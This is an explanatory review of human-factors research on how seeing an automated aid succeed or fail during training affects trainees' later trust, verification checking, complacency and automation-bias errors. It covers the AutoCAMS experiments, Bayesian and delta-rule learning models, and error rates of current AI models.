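# How the Reliability People See in Training Shapes Their Later Trust in Automation

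## Trust, reliance and automation bias

An automated aid is a system that detects, diagnoses, recommends or acts for a person who remains responsible for the result. Examples include autopilots, alarm systems in power station control rooms, and software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. Some aids are AI systems, but many are not. People usually get some training with an aid before anything depends on it, and much of what they know about it when the real work begins comes from what they saw it do in training.

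In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students in Berlin to supervise a simulated life-support system with the help of a diagnostic aid. One student practised on ten faults, and the aid detected and correctly explained all ten. Another also practised on ten faults, but the aid missed two, and the experimenter's feedback made sure the student noticed. Both had heard the same warning that the aid could fail.

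Research on trainees has found that those who practise with an aid that never errs tend to check it less afterwards and are more likely to follow it when it is wrong. It has also found that those who start with an aid that often fails may continue to distrust it after it has improved. A trainer who tries to prevent one of these problems can therefore cause the other.

Error-free training is practice in which the aid makes no mistakes, whatever its true reliability (the share of cases it gets right). Failure exposure is practice in which the aid makes at least one mistake that the trainee can notice.

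### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of vulnerability that follows once someone has acted. Lee and See separated the attitude from the intention and the behaviour, using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of that sequence, when the person follows an automated aid's advice or leaves a task to it.

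Trust, in Lee and See's words, "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, which often also depends on circumstances. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Another may doubt the aid but use it anyway, because the workload is heavy or because they doubt themselves more. A researcher who measures only trust or only reliance therefore cannot safely infer the other.

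Calibration is the match between a person's trust in an aid and the aid's actual reliability. Trust can be too high or too low, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A single instance of either is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a person who knows that an aid is right 94 times in 100, and has no other information, does best to follow it every time and will still be wrong six times.

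### Complacency and automation bias

People usually have other information besides an automated aid, but they stop looking at it. Complacency means checking an aid less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives the typical example of pilots who rely so heavily on the autopilot that they neglect to monitor it.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Its 40 participants flew a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it switched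 between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. Constant reliability seems to have mattered as well as high reliability, since the constant condition included unreliable automation too, although the result is often remembered as a danger of very reliable automation. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

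Automation bias is a related idea that grew out of work on decision aids. Mosier and Skitka described it in 1996 as the use of an aid's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on the aid's wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added in 1999 that people may make commission errors either because they do not look for evidence against the advice or because they find it and discount it.

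Skitka (1998), in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students did a simplified flight task in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and reported each waypoint they passed on a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told this half that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

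A student made an omission error by failing to respond to an event the monitor had not announced, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it, who had to watch the same gauges and map, missed only 0.18. A student made a commission error by following the monitor's directions when the gauge or map on the same screen contradicted them. Students did this on an average of 3.92 of the six occasions, and only one student never did it. Overall, students with the monitor still performed better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

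In a questionnaire at the end of Skitka's experiment, students who had used the monitor estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated its reliability but still followed it far too readily. The estimates came after the session, so some students may have thought better of the monitor earlier on, and an estimate of reliability is a belief rather than an attitude. Still, anyone who had seen only the questionnaire would have predicted too little reliance. Attitudes were also related to errors, as students who felt more strongly that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66.

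In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention playing the central part in both. They found both in experts as well as novices. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Exposing people to failures during training may still reduce the number of errors, even if it does not prevent the bias.

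### The AutoCAMS simulation

Counting the failures people miss is an indirect way to study complacency, since a person can check diligently and still overlook something. Several key experiments on training therefore use AutoCAMS, a simulation that records the checking itself. Researchers adapted it from an earlier task for studying how stress affects complex work.

The operator supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. The system runs automatically until a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor malfunctions. A master alarm then lights up and the aid displays a diagnosis. The operator has to send a repair order that names the right cause, and must manually keep the affected part of the system within its limits during the 60-second repair. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has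 to continue the manual control. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three versions of the aid: one that only diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the necessary actions, and one that carried out those actions once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis.

Operators can check the diagnosis independently against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, since each fault has its own pattern of symptoms. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds, so the log records each look. Meanwhile, operators must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a "communication link" icon that appears at unpredictable moments. These secondary tasks create competing demands, and Parasuraman and colleagues saw no complacency without such demands.

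Verification means checking the aid's output against independent information before accepting it. To score it, the researchers work out beforehand which readings an operator needs in order to confirm each diagnosis. They then count how many of those the operator opened between the alarm and the first repair order:

verification score = needed readings opened ÷ readings needed

If a diagnosis takes four readings to confirm and the operator opens three, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the operator accepted the diagnosis without any check, and a score of 1 means a complete check. The hardest faults also require the operator to try two control actions and watch what happens, and these actions count towards the total.

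Scores from different experiments are not always comparable, because researchers have defined "needed" readings in two ways. Bahner and colleagues counted every reading relevant to a diagnosis, and their participants opened about 60% of them. Manzey and colleagues also counted only the strictly necessary readings, and participants in their first experiment opened 93.5% of those. Over the session, these participants opened fewer of the readings that were relevant but not strictly necessary, while their score on the stricter count held steady. Manzey and colleagues interpreted this as a sensible way to save effort. The score is also an imperfect measure of complacency, because it measures how incomplete a check was, but whether a complete check was worth the time depends on how often the aid fails and how serious a mistake would be.

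The score applies only once the aid has raised an alarm. To see whether operators keep watch while the aid is silent, Bahner and colleagues counted clicks per minute during the two minutes before each fault. They recorded an omission error if the aid missed a fault and the operator failed to respond before conditions in the cabin became extreme. They recorded a commission error if the operator sent the repair order that matched a wrong diagnosis from the aid.

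The difficulty of the faults does not fully explain commission errors in AutoCAMS. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 participants with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to check the diagnosis, but they had spent less time on each one than the people who caught the mistake. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these participants had not taken in what they looked at. In a second experiment, with 88 participants, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Five people had followed the aid after a complete check, and four of them could not correctly report what had been on the screen.

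In the second experiment, trust and reliance also changed differently over time. (Reichenbach and colleagues had reported the same experiment two years earlier, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.) Participants rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, in a question hidden among 17 others. For one group, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session and then got the next 20 right. This group's trust dropped sharply, then rose slowly as the correct diagnoses accumulated, and had largely recovered by the end of the session. But the group did not check less as its trust recovered. It opened about 97% of the necessary readings throughout, more than a group that had seen no failure.

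### Telling trainees and showing them

Trainees can learn about an aid's reliability in several ways, and we can make sense of the experiments only by distinguishing between them. One way is to give trainees a figure. In a series of written scenarios, Skitka told participants that the automation and the ordinary gauges were each 99%, 80% or 50% reliable and asked what they would do.

A general warning gives no reliability figure. In the AutoCAMS experiments, for example, the researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Other warnings also describe the errors people make. In another of Skitka's experiments, one group was told that users tend to over-rely on decision aids, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) applies this approach to AI, with three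 experiments in a medical setting on whether explicit warnings about an AI's errors and biases protect people's own decisions.

Direct experience, meaning what trainees see the aid do, includes its successes and can contradict what they have heard. For example, some students were told that the aid might fail and then watched it handle ten faults out of ten. Bahner and colleagues warned both of their groups, so the difference between the groups measures what experiencing failure adds to a warning. The experiment cannot show the effect of the warning alone, because there was no unwarned group.

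## What a short training session can show about an aid's reliability

A training session can be error-free without anyone planning it. If an aid is usually right and the session is short, a trainee may simply not meet one of its mistakes. The chance of this depends on the aid's reliability (r) and the number of practice cases (n):

chance of an error-free session = r^n

An aid that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of making no errors in 10 practice cases, and a 36% chance of making none in 20. The table gives the chance of an error-free session for some other aids.

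| Aid's reliability | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Suppose 100 trainees each practise on ten different cases with the 95% aid. On average, 60 will see it make no mistakes (a score of 100%), 31 or 32 will see one (90%), and the rest will see two or more (80% or lower). None can see it score 95%, because that score is impossible with ten cases, and most will see a score higher than its true reliability. Two colleagues from the same course may also disagree about the aid because they saw it perform differently.

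### What ten clean cases leave open

We can also turn the calculation round and ask how bad an aid could be and still plausibly produce a clean session. By the usual convention, a failure rate is compatible with the session if it would produce one at least 5% of the time. For ten cases, the highest such rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

An aid that fails in a quarter of all cases will still get through about one ten-case session in 18 without a mistake. After 20 cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the aid's failure rate is 14%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 cases without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299, which is more practice than most courses have time for.

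These figures assume that a mistake on one case doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on the next, and that the practice cases come from the same mix as the real work. Neither assumption is safe. When failures come in clusters, a short session is more likely to miss them altogether. For example, an aid that is always right on 19 days out of 20 and always wrong on the twentieth, perhaps because a sensor ices up, is 95% reliable. A ten-case session on a single day has a 95% chance of containing no mistakes, compared with 60% if the mistakes were independent.

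Trainers also choose the practice cases, and they have good reason to choose easy ones, since a beginner still learning the controls cannot learn much from an ambiguous case. Suppose an aid is right on 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and 30% of the real work is hard, so its overall reliability is about 93%. The aid would make no errors half the time on ten practice cases with the same mix as the real work, but 90% of the time on ten easy ones. With only easy cases, the 26% bound applies only to easy cases, and the session gives no information about hard ones.

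Selecting the practice trials can also make an aid look worse than it is. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) gave participants eight practice trials with an automated threat detector and made sure these included a missed threat and a false alarm as well as correct responses. People can learn from such a session what each kind of mistake looks like, but not how often mistakes happen, and Chung and Yang told participants so both before and after the practice.

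### A Bayesian estimate

A trainee's best estimate of reliability depends on what they believed beforehand as well as on what they saw. Bayesian inference combines the two. In the simplest version, the trainee starts with no idea how reliable the aid is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The expected reliability after practice is then

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

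The formula works as though the trainee had already seen one success and one failure before the session, so the estimate stays below 100% even if the aid makes no errors during training.

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, trainees who start from a uniform prior should expect a reliability of 11/12, or 0.92, after seeing no misses in ten cases, and 9/12, or 0.75, after seeing two. If the aid then fails in 3 of the next 14 cases, it is right 79% of the time. The error-free group would have expected about one failure and the other group three or four, so the second group's estimate is much closer. If the aid had instead proved 95% reliable, the error-free group's estimate would have been closer. Seeing failures therefore improves the estimate only when they are roughly as common in training as they are afterwards.

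A Bayesian learner gives every case the same weight, regardless of when it happened. After the 14 further cases, the two estimates are 0.85 and 0.77, and the gap has shrunk from 17 percentage points to 8. Further experience would keep shrinking the gap, though never quite to zero.

Few trainees, however, start with no expectations about an aid's reliability. Someone who has heard good things about the aid might begin as though they had already seen it succeed 19 times and fail once. This person would estimate its reliability at 0.97 after seeing it succeed in ten training cases, and still at 0.90 if it failed in two of the ten. Both estimates are too high for an aid that is right 79% of the time.

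### The delta rule

People may not keep a tally of successes and failures at all. Psychologists often describe learning with the delta rule, in which the learner keeps only a current estimate and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a starting estimate of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first success moves the estimate a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 1, to 0.55. After 20 successes it stands at 0.94. A single failure then takes it down to 0.85, and it needs about nine successes to get back. (In the AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover most of the way from an early failure.)

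The failure lowers the learner's estimate by 0.09, while the success before it raised the estimate by less than 0.01. The learning rate is the same for both, but the failure has more effect because it is further from what the learner expected. One mistake therefore lowers the estimate more for an aid with a good record than for an aid with a poor one.

The delta rule also makes the order of events matter, because each case counts for a little more than the one before it. If an aid is right in 19 cases out of 20, the learner finishes with an estimate of 0.93 when the one failure comes first and 0.84 when it comes last. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior finishes at 0.91 either way. With a rate of 0.1, any difference between two trainees at the end of training halves every six or seven cases, provided they then see the same things. If people learned like this, the effects of a training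 session would wear off within a few dozen cases of real use. With a rate of 0.01, the same difference would take 69 cases to halve.

### How people's estimates move

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland and colleagues, 2024) tested which kind of learning people use by comparing eight models on data from three earlier experiments with a total of 240 students. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) had reported two of those experiments.

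In all three experiments, students classified a vessel on a maritime display as one of six types, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how likely the aid was to be right about the next vessel. Nobody told them when the aid's reliability changed.

- In the first experiment, the aid was right on either 90% or 60% of the first 40 vessels. It was then right on 75% of the next 80 for everyone.
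- In the second, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, starting with the high figure for one group and the low figure for another. For a third group it stayed at 75%.
- In the third, it started at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 vessels, and then returned to 90% for the last 80.

On average, the students' judgements followed the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind and never fully caught up. The outcome of the latest case also strongly influenced the next judgement (a recency effect). The slider reset to 50 before every judgement, which may have drawn answers towards the middle and caused part of the shortfall.

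Strickland and colleagues fitted each model to each student separately and scored it on how closely it matched the judgements, with a penalty for complexity. The models included the Bayesian learner, which assumes that the aid has a single fixed reliability. They also included the delta rule, three models in which people recall particular past cases, and one in which people change their estimate only when they have enough evidence that it is wrong. A baseline model assumed no learning.

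The best model overall was a version of the delta rule with two learning rates. It assumes that a person keeps two running estimates, one slow and one fast. They normally report the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something has changed. This model came first in seven of the eight conditions, and in the eighth too once the researchers excluded one student with very unusual answers. The plain delta rule did reasonably well, but it could not match both the large effect of the latest case and the slow drift over many cases.

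Average fitted rates ranged across the conditions from 0.01 to 0.04 for the slow estimate and from 0.11 to 0.44 for the fast one. In the group that began with the 95% aid, the averages were a starting estimate of 0.74, a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a switching threshold of 0.30. A person with exactly these values would report 0.81 after ten successes and 0.78 after one failure. A second immediate failure would push the two estimates more than 0.30 apart, and the report would drop to 0.42. After one more success it would return to 0.77. Perhaps no student behaved exactly like this, but the example shows how a person can seem to forget a failure almost at once while a small part of its effect persists.

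Hutchinson and colleagues found that students who had experienced low reliability gave lower estimates later, when reliability was high, and they described the effect as durable. The slow estimate could also explain this effect. The average slow rate in the group that began with the 55% aid was 0.01. At that rate, two-thirds of any difference in the slow estimate would remain after 40 cases.

Reliance depended on more than these estimates. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they rated its reliability above their own. After a period of low reliability, their acceptance of advice diverged further from their estimates of the aid.

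The task also favoured quick learning. Students had nothing else to do, found out after every vessel whether the aid had been right, and had to state an estimate each time. At work, people often have other tasks and may never learn that the aid made a mistake. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop updating and rely on earlier judgements, in which case impressions from training would last longer than expected from the fitted learning rates.

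### How much one failure costs

Ratings of trust show a similar pattern. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people a picture-recognition test with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. On each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, read the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

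The average effect of a recommendation depended on what else happened in the trial:

| Aid's recommendation | Participant's first choice | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

A failure changed trust two to four times as much as a success. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that failures have a stronger influence, in line with earlier studies. But the delta rule predicts a similar difference without giving failures any special weight. If someone's trust is at 70 and each outcome moves it 6% of the way towards 0 or 100, a failure lowers it by 4.2 points and a success raises it by 1.8. If successes and failures changed trust equally, trust in an aid that is right 80% of the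 time would rise to the top of the scale.

The delta rule does not explain all of these results. It predicts that a failure should lower trust more in a highly reliable aid than in a less reliable one, but Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the three levels of reliability. It also leaves out the consequences of a failure. Participants whose first choice was correct lost less trust in the aid if they kept that choice than if they switched to the aid's wrong answer. An aid's mistake in a training session may therefore lower trust more if the trainee acts on it.

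### Differences between people

Averages can hide differences in how people learn. In the comparison by Strickland and colleagues, one model fit clearly better than the rest for 83% of the students. Among these students, the Bayesian model fit best for at most 9% in any condition, and for none in five of the eight conditions. One of the two versions of the delta rule fit best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. The no-learning model fit best for 7% to 47%, with the highest share where reliability had dropped only briefly and slightly. Some of the students best fit by the no-learning model may not have been trying to track the aid.

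Chung and Yang seem at first to have found the opposite, since they classed 91 of their 130 participants as "Bayesian decision makers". Participants used a joystick to steer a drifting circle towards a target while a detector indicated whether drone photographs contained a threat. They could look at only one display at a time, so checking the photographs took time away from steering. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time, depending on the group. After each of the 100 trials, participants learned whether the detector had been right and then rated their trust in it.

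Chung and Yang modelled trust with an extended version of the Bayesian formula:

trust = (a + u × successes) ÷ (a + u × successes + b + v × failures)

Here a and b stand for the good and bad expectations a person starts with, and u and v for the weight they give to each success and failure. Setting all four to 1 gives the estimate from a uniform prior. Chung and Yang fitted the four values to each person, then sorted people by their average trust and by how much their ratings differed from the model's predictions.

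The 91 Bayesian decision makers had fairly high trust and stayed close to the model. Another 25 people, the "disbelievers", fitted the model almost as well but had very low trust in the detector throughout. On average, their fitted weight for a failure was about 15 times their weight for a success, while the Bayesian decision makers weighted the two about equally. The remaining 14, the "oscillators", had ratings that swung too widely for the model to fit.

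"Bayesian" describes Chung and Yang's model more loosely than it does Strickland and colleagues' model, because each person could have their own starting expectations and weights. Chung and Yang also did not test their model against a delta rule, and their detector's reliability never changed during the session, so they were less likely to detect people giving more weight to recent cases. The two results are compatible if many people change their trust gradually and in a sensible direction, but few give every past case equal weight.

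Disbelievers followed the detector without checking on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian decision makers. The disbelievers scored lower on steering and were not significantly better at detecting threats. A trainer would find it hard to identify such people beforehand. Chung and Yang built a decision tree that predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy from seven personal characteristics, including neuroticism and expectations of automation. Since 70% of the participants were Bayesian decision makers, guessing that type every time would be about as accurate overall, although it would never identify a disbeliever or an oscillator.

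### Practice with current AI models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. At 97% accuracy, a model has a 54% chance of making no errors in a practice session of 20 such questions.

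That figure again assumes independence, and Kelly and colleagues provide some evidence on whether this assumption holds. They wrote questions in groups of four close variants and asked each question six times. When a model failed one variant, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so the simple formula is a fair approximation for different questions, even similar ones, but not for repeats of the same question. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its repeated answers were independent, it would get the same question right four times in a row about 91% of the time, but it did so 97.5% of the time. A trainee who repeats a question to test such a model will therefore learn little from a second correct answer.

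Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier group had answered wrong, so the 97% is not a general measure of how reliable these models are. Equally simple everyday questions would probably produce longer runs without an error, and difficult professional work could produce shorter ones.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in identifying what was in an image, so a trainee who practises only on text could see no mistakes from a model that will make them once the work involves images. A trainer also can't easily tell which cases will be hard for the model. People did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the models did best on the mathematical questions and worst on the visual ones. A trainer who tried to expose the model's limits with difficult-looking calculations might well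 see it get every one right.

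## The case for letting trainees see the aid fail

A trainer who expects the aid to make no mistakes during a short session can introduce one on purpose. The argument for doing so starts with an experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008. Twenty-four people operated AutoCAMS with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. One group received some wrong diagnoses during training, while the other was only told that the aid might fail.

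In a summary of the work, Bahner and colleagues report that the group that had received wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly in the test that followed. The failures reduced complacency but did not remove it.

The evidence on commission errors is weaker. According to Manzey and colleagues, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. These five had generally checked less than the others. The experiment therefore links training to checking, and checking to errors, but five errors are too few to link training to errors directly. With 12 people in each group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had come from the same group, since a split of four to one would give a p-value of about 0.3.

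### One early failure

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues had a better chance of showing an effect on errors. It involved 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. On the first day, the students spent about four hours learning to identify and manage seven faults by hand. On the second day, they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed continued. On the third day, they first used the version of the aid that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis.

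All 88 students began with a short practice in which the aid made no mistakes. The researchers also told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it.

The groups differed only in the main session. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for two groups but not for the other two. Within each pair, one group then received five correct diagnoses over half an hour and the other received 20 over two hours. Every group finished with a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers counted how many students followed it. They had told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could guess when the session was about to end.

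| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure thus went with a fall of about three-quarters in commission errors.

In the two groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, a statistically significant difference. If a typical diagnosis takes three steps to confirm, a student at 92.0% skips one step in about every four faults, and a student at 97.4% skips one in about every 13. The more thorough group did not take significantly longer over its checks.

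In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell after the final wrong diagnosis to slightly below its starting level. In the group with an early failure, the second failure lowered trust less than the first had. Manzey and colleagues estimated that trust needed about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the first failure, but this figure is approximate because students rated their trust only between blocks. At the last rating before the second failure, after 15 correct diagnoses, the early-failure group still trusted the aid less than the other group did.

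This is close to the ideal result for a trainer. The students regained their trust in the aid, as they should have after it had been right 20 times in a row, but they kept checking it.

### How success reduces checking

Reichenbach and colleagues explain over-reliance with two feedback loops, one driven by success and one by failure. Each time the aid gives a correct diagnosis, the operator trusts it a little more, and after enough of them the operator puts less effort into checking. Checking less saves effort and does no harm as long as the aid is right, so the operator is likely to check even less the next time. Other researchers had called a similar process "learned carelessness".

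When operators see the aid fail, they trust it less and start checking it more again. Reichenbach and colleagues expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a success, because earlier research had found that even one failure can considerably reduce an operator's trust.

If this account is right, error-free training is uninformative and also encourages a bad habit. Because the aid never fails, a trainee who skips a check suffers no consequences. The trainee therefore practices skipping checks along with the task, and nothing prompts them to start checking again.

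A trainer also can't count on the real work to correct the habit of not checking. A failure can only change the habits of operators who notice it, and those who have stopped checking are less likely to notice. In AutoCAMS, operators soon find out that a diagnosis was wrong, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. But a doctor who accepts a wrong "all clear" from an aid may not find out for months, if ever. In training, the trainer knows which diagnoses are wrong and can make sure the trainee knows too.

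The experiment's results fit the failure half of this account well. A failure lowered trust, and students who had seen one checked more and made fewer errors. But checking stayed high while trust recovered, so trust cannot be the only thing that controls checking. Students may have formed a habit of checking after the early failure, or they may have learned that the aid is sometimes wrong and still believed this after their trust recovered.

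The evidence on success fits less well. Trust rose with success, as expected. But if success also wears down checking, the students who saw no early failure should have checked less over their two hours, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant decline. Errors should also have been more common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but three of 22 students followed the wrong diagnosis after the long run and six of 22 after the short one. Chance would produce a difference at least that large nearly half the time, so the longer run probably did not protect anyone, but there is no sign that it did harm.

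Never having seen the aid fail therefore explains trainees' over-reliance in these data better than a gradual build-up of successes does. If that is the cause, trainers can't limit the problem by keeping the error-free session short, as they could if over-reliance grew with each success.

A build-up could still have taken place without showing in the results. Students in the longer condition spent an extra hour and a half with the simulation and may have become better at recognising faults, which would have offset any growing carelessness. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students without an aid diagnosed 87% of faults correctly in the first block and 91% on average in the next three. Trust was also high by the end of practice, so much of the build-up may have happened before the researchers began to measure it. A two-hour session may also be too short, since Manzey and colleagues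 point out that such effects usually develop over months and years of real work.

### Three routes to a commission error

More checking prevents commission errors only if people make them because they check too little. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had described two causes of these errors, not looking for contrary evidence and discounting it. Manzey and colleagues added a third, which is looking at the evidence without taking it in.

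Of the 11 students who made a commission error in the second experiment, six had checked incompletely. One had discounted the readings and could not clearly explain why. The other four had looked without taking in what they saw.

Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right. It was actually much lower. They may have seen what they expected to see, or they may have inferred the reading from the diagnosis, since they were questioned just after accepting it. Poor memory in general is a less likely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

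The viewing times from the first experiment do not depend on memory. While the aid was right, students who later followed its wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as those who later caught it. The two groups differed only when the aid gave the wrong diagnosis. The students who caught it slowed down, while the others continued at their usual pace.

The share of commission errors that came from incomplete checking varies between experiments. It was 7 of 18 in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 6 of 11 in their second, and about 80% in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, where people checked much less overall. In that last experiment, participants who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. Getting people to check more should therefore help most where they now check little.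 If they already open nine out of ten readings, most of the remaining errors may come from inattention.

Seeing the aid fail in training plausibly also reduces inattention, because someone who has seen a reading contradict the aid has a reason to read the next one properly. The verification score cannot show this, since it counts a reading as checked once the operator has opened it.

In the second experiment, students who saw an early failure checked more and made fewer errors, but the experiment also doesn't show that they made fewer errors because they checked more. The evidence on checking comes from the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, which made almost the same number of errors (three without an early failure and two with one). Most of the difference in errors comes from the two groups with five correct diagnoses, where six students followed the wrong diagnosis in the group without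 an early failure and none did in the group with one. Closer attention to each reading could account for some of the benefit.

### How firm the result is

The difference between nine errors and two is barely large enough to count as evidence. Manzey and colleagues report a chi-square of 5.10 (p < 0.03), but that test is unreliable when counts are small. The usual continuity correction reduces the chi-square to about 3.7 and raises the p-value to about 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, also gives 0.05. If one of the nine students had caught the mistake, the p-value would have been 0.09.

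The size of the benefit is just as uncertain. People who saw the early failure had an error rate 16 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points to about 30. To prevent one error the next time the aid gives a wrong diagnosis, a trainer would have to show the failure to about 50 people if the reduction is 2 points, but only three or four if it is 30.

Error rates also vary widely for reasons unrelated to earlier failures. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid made its first mistake after 18 correct diagnoses, and 43% of the students followed it. In the second experiment, 14% did so after 20 correct diagnoses. Both groups had practised with an error-free aid and heard a warning. The wrong diagnosis may have been easier to spot in the second experiment. To estimate how many errors a failure in training would prevent, a trainer therefore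 needs to know how many people make those errors without it, and laboratory figures are a poor guide to that.

Another difficulty is that the failure came at the start of the test session, after formal training had ended. Students may have taken it more seriously than a mistake in a practice exercise, which they might have blamed on the exercise. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, however, the failures came during training, and participants checked more afterwards. Two experiments therefore support the effect on checking. The evidence for the effect on commission errors comes mainly from one experiment, in which the failure came after training and the result was borderline.

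In both experiments the aid failed by giving wrong diagnoses, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of failure. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, trainees who saw the aid miss faults altogether were no better than the others at catching a wrong diagnosis.

### Error-free starts with other aids

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* shows how much harm a wrong answer can do after a run of correct ones, though it does not test whether letting trainees see the aid fail reduces that harm. Participants worked on a simulated process-control task, and those with an aid saw it perform perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell in both cases, but much more when the aid was wrong.

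This comparison helps to rule out the explanation that people make commission errors because a good aid leaves them out of practice. If that were the main problem, they should have done about as badly without the aid as with a wrong one. They did better without it, so most of the loss in accuracy seems to have come from the wrong answer itself.

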